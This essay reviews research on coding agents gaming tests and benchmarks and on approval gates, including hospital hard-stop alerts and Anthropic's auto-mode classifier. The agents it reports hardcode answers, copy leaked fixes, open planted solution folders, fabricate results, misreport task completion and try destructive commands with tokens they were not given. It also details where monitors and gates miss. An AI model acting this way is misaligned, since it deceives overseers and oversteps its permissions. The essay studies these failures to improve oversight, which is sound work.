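Agents usually passed almost all the visible tests, whatever model they ran on, but many failed a large share of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

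Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some. Giving agents more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combined features, with mixed results. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on a compiler task grew by 25 points. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement there is about three tests.

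### Gaming or weak work

An honest, mediocre programmer would have a positive gap too, because making features work together is harder than building each one separately. Zhao and colleagues, however, treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests.

The researchers' own inspection of the programs points mostly to weak work, and deliberate exploits were rare. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts couldn't share information. Weaker models also had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, which fits weak work better than deliberate exploitation.

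In the compiler task, one agent clearly cheated. It stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, and its "compiler" looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, which was the table. If a company lets an agent try many times and keeps the version that does best on a fixed check, even an agent that rarely cheats may end up submitting a cheat.

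The researchers also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nobody had used these visible tests to develop it, so gaming them can't explain the 14.5-point gap. In most of its failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, a case that the tests used to develop it had never covered.

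A gate that relied on the visible tests would approve a bad database whether the agent was dishonest or just not very good. The cause matters because weak work should become less common as models improve, while more capable agents may be better at deliberately finding gaps in the tests. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to know what the agent did during the run.

### An audit of passing runs

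*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of such records at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The audit covered 3,810 runs in which agents had passed tasks from five benchmarks. Software flagged suspicious steps, an AI model judged each run, and a second model challenged the verdict. If the two disagreed, another model decided.

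The audit counted a pass as a confirmed violation only if the record showed that the agent knowingly chose a specific way around the task and that this affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. It put other undeserved passes in a separate category. In one of these, the agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the task called for an existing one. Two of the researchers labeled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all of those.

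The largest changes between models were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs in real software projects. The table covers tasks that each company's models passed.

| Model | Tasks passed | Confirmed violations | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
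| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

Violations rose steeply in both companies' models, then fell just as steeply. Most of the fall was a decline in one kind of cheating, in which the agent finds a copy of the official fix that was left accessible in its environment.

### Reading the trend across generations

Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, mainly because the runs came from existing evaluations that differed in their software and in the models' access to the internet and to the projects' stored history. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may have cheated less because they had fewer opportunities, and the researchers decline to attribute the difference to better alignment.

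The set of tasks counted also changes, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and failed tasks are left out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 did not pass 13 of the matched tasks that Fable 5 passed, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's cheating rate was 67%, so the change in tasks explains only about 7 points of the fall.

The number of attempts also differed, which works in the opposite direction. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt cheated. The extra attempts could only raise Opus 4.7's figure, so the increase to 73% might have been larger with equal attempts. The Anthropic and OpenAI series also used different tasks, so the 11% and the 0% don't show which company's newest model is more honest.

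Fable 5 passed 13 of the 70 tasks without a confirmed violation, and Fable 5.1 passed 32. Ordinary benchmark scores would have included the passes with violations, making Fable 5.1 look worse, with 36 passes to Fable 5's 52. Some of Fable 5's violations may have been on tasks it could have solved honestly, so its ability was probably better than 13 suggests.

Fable 5's 73% violation rate also depends on the benchmark. The audit found violations in 1.5% of the tasks the model passed on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and none on a benchmark of tool use.

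Even so, the audit gives good reason not to rely on old test results. Among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both models passed, only Fable 5 cheated on 25, and only Opus 4.7 cheated on one. A developer who had tested those 25 checks with Opus 4.7 would have found nothing wrong.

### Differences between models

Results also varied widely between models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 older models on data and programming tasks. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning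 Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made exploits substantially more common. Every model tested exploited the wording of its tasks in most of the eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding.

Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat, and the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and OpenAI's o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The smallest increases could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that a model's not cheating on easy tasks is weak evidence that it won't cheat on hard ones.

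In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put a folder containing the solution and the tests into each of 89 tasks. They recorded whether the agent opened the files, which avoided the need to judge its behavior. The table shows how often each model opened them under different instructions.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
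|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 16% |

The first column may overstate dishonesty. Roth and colleagues say a notice in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the wording they print only explains what the files are for. In its final report on one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the file and offered to redo the task without it. But the figures leave out any cheating that didn't involve the folder.

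Even the explicit ban had a gap. In one run, after executing files from the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not executing them.

How the models rank on cheating also depends on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. In one, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating, and all four cheated on at least 78% of tasks. In the other, none cheated on more than 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on the contradictory tests. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that no agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems, and concludes that reward hacking requires an opportunity. A company therefore can't apply a model's general rate of cheating to its own gate.

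### What agents do unprompted and on request

Nobody asked the agents in these studies to cheat. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three models with public weights on two coding benchmarks and found even higher rates of attempted cheating. Under standard instructions, the agents tried to get an existing solution in 56% to 91% of runs. These figures come from a panel of AI judges, which agreed with human reviewers about 88% of the time.

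Cutting off the internet barely changed how often the agents tried, though on one of the benchmarks it more than halved the success of two of the models. Telling the agents to build the solution independently was much more effective, reducing attempts to between 1% and 14%. The standard instructions had neither allowed nor forbidden looking up a solution, which many human programmers would do without hesitation. The added instruction's large effect suggests that many of the attempts were not defiance, so the rates under the standard instructions are a poor guide to how often agents would break an explicit rule. The remaining attempts are more worrying because the agents made them despite a direct prohibition.

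In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents 20 difficult tasks, blocked internet access and deleted every later version of the code, so there were no solutions to find. Nearly every model still looked for them, first in the project's stored history and then across the whole machine, and some also tested whether the network block held. They did this mostly on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with one flagged task that Gui considers ordinary engineering. Some of the other models' searches may also have been innocent, since programmers often look through installed software as part of their job. Still, the results show that an agent may keep testing a barrier even when there is no solution behind it.

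In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass the checks on 1,968 tasks by cheating, without showing them the checks' code. At least one model passed dishonestly on 323 tasks, or 16%. A quarter of passing runs were honest solutions, even though the researchers had told the models not to solve the tasks normally.

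*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches a benchmark's code for flaws. The tool found 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

An attack on request shows that a gap exists and that a requester can reach it. It doesn't show how often an agent would use the gap unasked. The share of requests that exploit a gap is roughly

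(share with a reachable gap) × (share of those in which the agent uses it).

If 16% of requests offered an opening and an agent took it a third of the time, about 5% would get through dishonestly. The company can lower the first figure by repairing its rules. It has less control over the second, which may change whenever it adopts a new model.

### Repairing a check

Zhong and colleagues tried to automate repairs to checks with three AI agents. The first attacks the check, the second changes the check to block any attack that succeeds, and the third tries to solve the task honestly. The software keeps a repair only if the honest attempt still passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. In their main experiments, the attacker could read the check's code, and repairs made for one task could spread to others.

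They then tested the repaired checks against attacks by stronger models than the one that had made the repairs. Some attackers received instructions for a known exploit, and others had to find their own. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, the success rate of known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. Without instructions, attackers' success rate fell from 76% to 0% with one model and from 61% to 0% with another. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate fell only from 50% to 39% for known exploits, and from 39% to 17% for attacks without instructions.

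The difference probably comes from how the benchmarks are built. All the KernelBench tasks use the same check, so the researchers could measure the results on a single task, using a final check that combined repairs first made for 13 other tasks. Terminal-Bench tasks vary much more. Its known exploits were also harder to block, because people had devised them and because they targeted the software that the checks depend on. The most successful exploit still worked 73% of the time after the repairs, down from 87%. The payment gate is more like KernelBench in that a single rule handles every invoice.

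The repairs also blocked honest work. On Terminal-Bench, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%, so about one in seven of those that used to pass now failed. Whether the repairs are worth it depends on what share of requests are bad. If a gate had the same rates and 700 of 1,000 requests were bad, the repairs would stop about 158 bad approvals and wrongly refuse about 43 good requests. If only 50 were bad, they would stop about 11 bad approvals and wrongly refuse about 136 good requests.

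This problem was more extreme in KernelBench. To save effort, the researchers tested each repair against one standard solution instead of an agent's honest attempts. That solution didn't use the method recommended in the task instructions, so nobody noticed when the repairs blocked that method. The final check stopped every attack in the test, but it also rejected every honest solution. The researchers then had a model relax two of the restrictions. Honest solutions then passed 92% to 98% of the time, and the attacks still failed.

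A repair can even create new openings. In a version of the Terminal-Bench experiment where the attacking agent couldn't read the check's code, known exploits succeeded 43% of the time before the repairs and 51% after, counting only attacks that a judge confirmed as real exploits. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs added code the exploits could use. Each addition to the software that enforces a rule can introduce a weakness, though the extra conditions in the payment rule carried no such risk.

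Luo and colleagues followed three repairs in detail and found that blocking a recorded exploit may not be enough. In one case, the repair closed the route by which an agent had reached protected information, and the agent's commands failed when the researchers replayed them. But a second copy of a protected file remained elsewhere on the machine. The researchers discovered this only when they let agents try the task afresh, and an agent found the copy in one of seven new attempts.

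In another case, three models had downloaded the same reference design for a robot from different places online. Blocking those addresses would have left others, so the designers cut off internet access entirely. In nine new attempts, no agent reached the design, and one passed honestly. This resembles the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, except that here the designers could identify what all the routes had in common and block it. The company with the payment rule couldn't do this because it couldn't verify which invoices belonged to one purchase.

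Three cases are too few to show how often repairs fail in this way, but they support testing a repaired gate both with agents that try to get around it and with agents that make honest requests.

### Benchmark checks and gates built for security

Most benchmark designers did not expect an attacker. Wang and colleagues, whose tool attacked the ten benchmarks, found that many agents worked in the same environment as the check, could reach the answers, or could alter reports that the check relied on. A properly built approval gate avoids many of these weaknesses because it runs outside the agent's environment and protects its own records. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated repairs reduced the share of tasks that the tool could pass by cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%.

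Thaman measured how better separation affected unprompted cheating. With stricter checks of each step, protected grading files and less access to other files, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents completed 82.8% of tasks correctly, compared with 83.2% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

The SWE-Bench Pro figures are a poor estimate of how often an agent would get past a well-built gate, because most of those violations involved copying an answer, and a payment gate has no answer to copy. The figures are better evidence that capable agents will use a method their developers didn't intend if it lets them pass.

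Other failures would also occur with a gate that nobody can tamper with. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy. An automatic check tested whether the report contained the right kinds of numbers and whether a model file existed. The agent made up plausible numbers and supplied an empty file. The researchers caught this by recalculating the results themselves. An approval gate that relies on the requester's own records has the same weakness, even if it is separate from the agent.

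Some requirements cannot be verified by recalculation. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must erase a file so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, this looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no revision of the check could tell them apart without access to the underlying storage.

Real gates may also be easier to exploit than benchmarks in one respect. An agent on a benchmark often submits its work once and never learns why it failed, while an approval gate may explain each refusal and accept another try. Zhong and colleagues found that such information can help an attacker. On one KernelBench task, attackers who could read the check's code used an exploit twice, while 49 attempts without the code missed it. A company therefore has reason to show its rules to the people who test a gate but limit the detail in its refusals, although this would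 make it harder for honest agents to correct their requests.

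## Trials of gates that cannot be overridden

To learn whether a gate does more good than harm, researchers have to add it to a working system and count what changes, including the good requests it stops. Tests of how often agents get past a gate don't show this. The gates in the trials below are hard blocks or close to it. Nobody at the point of use can override a hard block, unlike a soft block, which the user can click past.

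### Four gates at a simulated airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* tests an AI agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks, with another model playing the customer. A run succeeds if the booking database ends up correct. The agent has a written policy, but the booking software doesn't enforce it, so the agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. When the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without gates, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any error message.

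The researchers then added four gates. One refuses a cancellation if the fare, timing, insurance or flight status makes it ineligible. The others check baggage changes, block any change to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it.

| Model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
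| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repetition makes it unlikely that the small model's improvement was luck. The result for GPT-5.2 is much less certain, because the researchers did not repeat it and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Both models are also old, and newer ones may break the policy less often, which would leave fewer violations for the gates to block.

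An agent can complete more tasks when a gate refuses some of its actions. A forbidden cancellation spoils the task for good, but an agent that has been refused can still do the right thing, such as telling the customer no. On the 26 tasks where a gate refused something, the small model's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it got right in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

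The researchers did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would work as well. Each refusal also came with a reason, so some of the improvement may come from the explanation rather than the block. Because the repetition used the same 50 tasks, the gates might do worse on new requests.

### A customer with a false story

In one task, the customer gives the agent a false time to make a forbidden cancellation look permissible. The agent handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate takes the time from the booking database, so nothing the customer tells the agent affects the decision.

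Here the customer has deceived the agent, which passes on the bad request in good faith. Reminding the agent of the rule would not help, because it has the facts wrong, not the rule.

This is the study's clearest evidence for fixed gates, but it comes from one task in which the airline had the true time on record. If the customer had lied about being ill, the gate would have had no record to check the claim against.

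### Right and wrong refusals

The researchers also audited the refusals. They counted one as correct if the benchmark's own solution to the task avoided the refused action too.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

Altogether, 60 of the 302 refusals were wrong, and 40 of those came from the baggage gate. An error in a fixed rule recurs every time the same case comes up.

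The perfect score for cancellations is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the 161 refusals are not all separate cases. An agent that repeats a refused request adds to the count each time. The score also leaves out any bad cancellations that the gate allowed.

The researchers credit this gate with almost all of the improvement, but their evidence is mixed. When they removed it from a version with five gates, success fell by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other gates raised success by 3 to 6 points, even when it was the passenger gate, whose refusals were all correct. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they give little reason to think that adding gates always helps.

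An agent may still fail its task after a gate correctly refuses an action. In one task, the small model kept running into the same gate instead of looking for a permitted plan, and it failed all five runs. On three of the tasks where the gates refused something, GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them.

### Where these gates do not help

According to the researchers, gates like these can't enforce policies that require someone to resolve an ambiguity, interpret the law or use human judgment. The airline rule about refunds for "health or weather reasons", discussed earlier, would therefore be hard to enforce. The gates also can't supply an action the agent left out.

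Gates also do not help, and may do harm, if the company's software already enforces its rules. In a simulated shop where it did, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without extra gates and 37 of 64 with them. The difference could be chance, but the researchers attribute most of it to a bug in the gates, which blocked corrected requests that the shop's software would have accepted.

The benefit was 30 points, instead of 12, on eight airline tasks chosen because they often led to violations. The researchers looked for a second benchmark that suited their gates but found none, so their positive result comes from a single simulated airline.

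### A rules file and an enforced gate

Many programmers put a file of rules for coding agents in their projects. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare such a file with an enforced gate. He built small projects that tempted agents to cross a boundary. In some, the permitted way to do a job was closed, but a route marked "do not use" was open. In others, the agent could find a destructive command and a powerful access token, or it came across planted instructions to send its own token to another address.

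Dhuri tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. In some runs the agent had a one-page rules file that included a rule about the boundary in question, and in others it had no file. Requests to the service passed through a gate that used no AI model and refused any request on a fixed list.

The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every request. In one run with the rules file, OpenCode tried the destructive command seven times, once with an administrator's token from a backup file. The rules file prohibited using credentials that the agent had not been given for the task.

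An error in Dhuri's script left the trial's main question unanswered. He had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but the script put the gate in front of every run with the rules file and every run with no file. The only ungated runs used a neutral file that contained no checkable rules. In 7 of those 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the service, which refused it in three of them. The trial therefore shows that the gate stopped the attempts, but not how many the rules file would have prevented on its own.

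The file may even have helped. Without it, OpenCode found and used an access token in all five runs that offered one. With the file, it tried this in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt. Dhuri also cites a more direct comparison, in which a tool called ContextCov turned rules files into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the agents only had the rules as instructions. Enforcement seems to help, but automatically generated checks still miss many violations.

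The rules file caused a different problem in ordinary programming tasks. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the scores of the other agents, which now included Google's Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule required an identifier for any operation that a user might retry, such as a payment, to prevent duplicates. Another required agents to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI followed the first rule even where the task hadn't mentioned an identifier, so its programs rejected the test requests, which had none. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete when its program passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

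Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the file was defensible, but argues that a control should not depend on which agent reads it. An enforced gate applies one reading to every agent. If that reading is wrong, as with the airline's baggage gate, the error affects every agent. This problem did not arise in Dhuri's trial because no task gave the agents a good reason to make a forbidden request. The trial therefore provides no evidence about wrongful refusals, which are better documented in medicine.

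### A hospital alert that delayed treatment

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through software that warns them about dangerous combinations. One such combination is warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger alert for this combination at two Philadelphia medical centers from August 2006 to February 2007. The alert blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls it a "nearly hard stop". The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened.

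With the new alert, clinicians gave up the order (did not reorder the drug within ten minutes) in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under the usual procedure. The alert was about four times as effective, but clinicians still went ahead in 43% of cases.

After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the new alert's group had not received a drug they needed in time. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The same board had at first rejected the trial because it considered the new alert so obviously effective that leaving some patients with the usual procedure would be unethical.

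Accounts differ on whether the delays did any harm. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that putting the alert in place "actually hurt people". The two statements may be compatible if Strom was counting the risk from the delays as harm.

The trial's main measure can't settle whether the alert was worthwhile, because it counts every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed both drugs. A rough calculation gives some idea. Under the usual procedure, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders, so the new alert stopped about 85 more:

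194 × (0.572 − 0.135) ≈ 85.

That is about 21 additional orders stopped for each known delay, so the alert did more good than harm only if stopping an order prevented, on average, more than 1/21 of the harm a delay caused. This may well be true, but not every patient who takes both drugs bleeds, and four delays are too few for a reliable estimate.

A complete ban would also have been a poor rule. About 300 patients a year at Penn Medicine's hospitals receive both drugs, and this is sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV. The rule "never combine these drugs" has a specification gap because it makes no exception for patients who need both.

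### Evidence from other hospitals

Researchers at Yale later reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in medical software. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops. Hard stops did better in three and about equally well in the fourth. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so the evidence that hard stops change what doctors do is stronger than the evidence that they help patients.

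*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, has the same weakness. It covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts, both hard and soft. Prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%), but only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomized trials and in 50 of the 56 other studies. Since randomized trials are generally more reliable, the overall figure is probably too favourable. The review also classes the delays in Strom's trial as unintended consequences that were not detrimental, which shows how easily a summary can omit the harm caused by a refusal.

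### False entries

The airline's cancellation gate takes its facts from a database, but many medical gates rely on what the doctor types in. A doctor who considers a hard stop a nuisance can sometimes avoid it by entering different information. In one study that TechTarget describes, researchers suspected that users were entering incorrect data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. In another, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, and some stopped using the template. When a third hospital system required a pain assessment, many clinicians completed it the fastest way they could, even if the record contradicted itself.

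Researchers measured the problem more directly in an emergency department in 2011. Doctors who wanted a CT scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs had to enter the result of a blood test, and the software warned them if the result made the scan look unnecessary. The researchers compared these entries with the laboratory's values for 1,296 patients. In 55 orders (4.2%), a wrong entry prevented a warning. The other wrong entries did not change what the doctor had to do.

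If all of these errors had been accidental, some would probably have caused needless warnings. The pattern therefore looks partly deliberate, although doctors who got a needless warning may have noticed the error and corrected it. The researchers found no missed clots, so the harm was probably some unnecessary scans. The software could have avoided the problem by taking the result directly from the laboratory.

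That solution isn't available when the gate requires a judgment. *Mandatory assignment of modified wells score before CT angiography for pulmonary embolism* covers another emergency department, with 96,507 visits over two years, where doctors had to enter a risk score before ordering the same kind of scan. The requirement improved neither the use of the scans nor the share that showed a clot. The score depends partly on how likely the doctor thinks a clot is, and a doctor who has already decided to order the scan probably thinks it fairly likely. The result doesn't show that anyone entered a false score.

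### Who pays for a wrongful refusal

In the Philadelphia trial, researchers designed the alert and doctors had to deal with it, but the patients were the ones whose drugs were delayed by its mistakes. They had no say in the rule and may not have known that a drug was late. At the airline, the customer would lose out if a baggage request were wrongly refused.

The organisation that runs a gate may hardly notice the problems caused by wrong refusals. A bad payment shows up in its accounts, and somebody will probably ask who approved it. When a gate refuses a good request, it leaves only a log entry that looks the same as the entry for a correct refusal. An organisation that learns mainly from its visible mistakes will therefore tend to make its gates too strict. The ethics board could act on the four delays only because the researchers were monitoring the patients, but few companies follow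 up the requests that their gates refuse.

Hard blocks are easiest to justify when the deciding fact is on record, the rule has few legitimate exceptions, and a wrongly refused person can wait. The airline's cancellation rule comes close to meeting all three conditions. The block on the drug combination met the first, but some patients needed both drugs and could not wait. After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals instead used a form of escalation in which a pharmacist calls any doctor who orders both drugs to discuss whether to change the prescription.

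## Coding agents in use, approved by users or by a classifier

Few of a coding agent's commands meet the conditions that make a hard block easy to justify. Deleting a folder may be routine or disastrous, depending on what it contains and what the user wants. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published on 24 March, introduced a mode in which an AI model, called the classifier, decides instead. This mode is probably the best-measured replacement for human approvers in everyday use.

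### Approval fatigue

People who see dozens of permission prompts a day may stop reading them, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of prompts in the company's March figures and 97% in its August figures.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most commands are harmless. The classifier itself allows more than 99% of harmless actions. Users' responses to plans are more telling. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, while at a prompt they decide only whether one command may run. The rejection rates for plans and commands would probably differ somewhat even if everyone read every prompt.

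Many users also avoided the prompts. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed practically any program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without a classifier, these users' commands would often have run with no review.

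### The three tiers of auto mode

Fixed rules decide the simplest cases. A built-in list allows tools that only read or search, and users can add their own rules. When auto mode starts, the software suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run, because it would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic warns that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

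Edits to files inside the project folder form the next tier and go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that a developer can inspect and reverse them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere. The classifier applies more than twenty plain-English rules against actions such as destroying data, sending confidential information outside the company and switching off logs. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full control of the account.

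Users can override many of these blocks. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a "soft" denial doesn't apply if the user has specifically asked for the action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. A "hard" denial, such as the one on sending private data outside, applies whatever the user says. However, the user can leave auto mode and run the command anyway, so it isn't a hard block in the sense used earlier, and a model interprets it, so it isn't a fixed rule. Anthropic tells organisations that need a guarantee to write a fixed deny rule, which the software applies before the classifier.

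Restrictions that a user states in conversation offer less protection. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but the restriction is lost if the software drops that message when it shortens a long conversation.

### What the classifier gets to read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' results or the agent's explanations, which might persuade it. When Anthropic tried including the results and explanations, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This is further evidence for withholding a requester's arguments, but the test added the explanations and results together, so it doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the explanations.

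The version that saw only commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it couldn't distinguish a deletion the user had ordered from one the agent chose on its own. Anthropic therefore kept the messages from the user, who can give permission, and removed those from the agent, which requests it.

Anthropic has since found a safer way to give the classifier some of the facts it misses because it can't read command results. When a command could discard work not yet saved to version control, Claude Code itself first checks whether any such work exists and passes the answer to the classifier.

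### Error rates at launch

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders it, this time with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that overstepped the user's instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

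| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, these rates mean that the reasoning stage avoids about 810 wrongful refusals and lets through about one more dangerous action. That seems worthwhile for ordinary programming, but not if the one action could destroy a company's records. The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

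In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's vague request as approval. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't asked for a force-push. The agent had not persuaded the classifier in these cases, because the classifier never received the agent's explanations.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial examples of harmful agent behavior. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it, mainly by giving it more facts about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

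### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,053 paid testers and the classifier each judged a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command had no effect.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
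| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding them to it would have gained very little.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed level. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They were working in a test environment, not on their own code, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. A developer with a live database to protect would probably take more care, so the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a careful reviewer would catch.

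The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a gate that refused everything would have scored 100%. Evidence on wrongful refusals must come from other sources, such as the 0.4% figure from launch. Anthropic's article also doesn't give the number of different commands used. If there were only a few, the experiment is strong evidence about people but much weaker evidence about how the classifier handles danger in general.

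No one tried to persuade the testers, who failed because they were inattentive or indifferent. The experiment therefore can't show how often a developer who reads every prompt would still believe an agent's false explanation.

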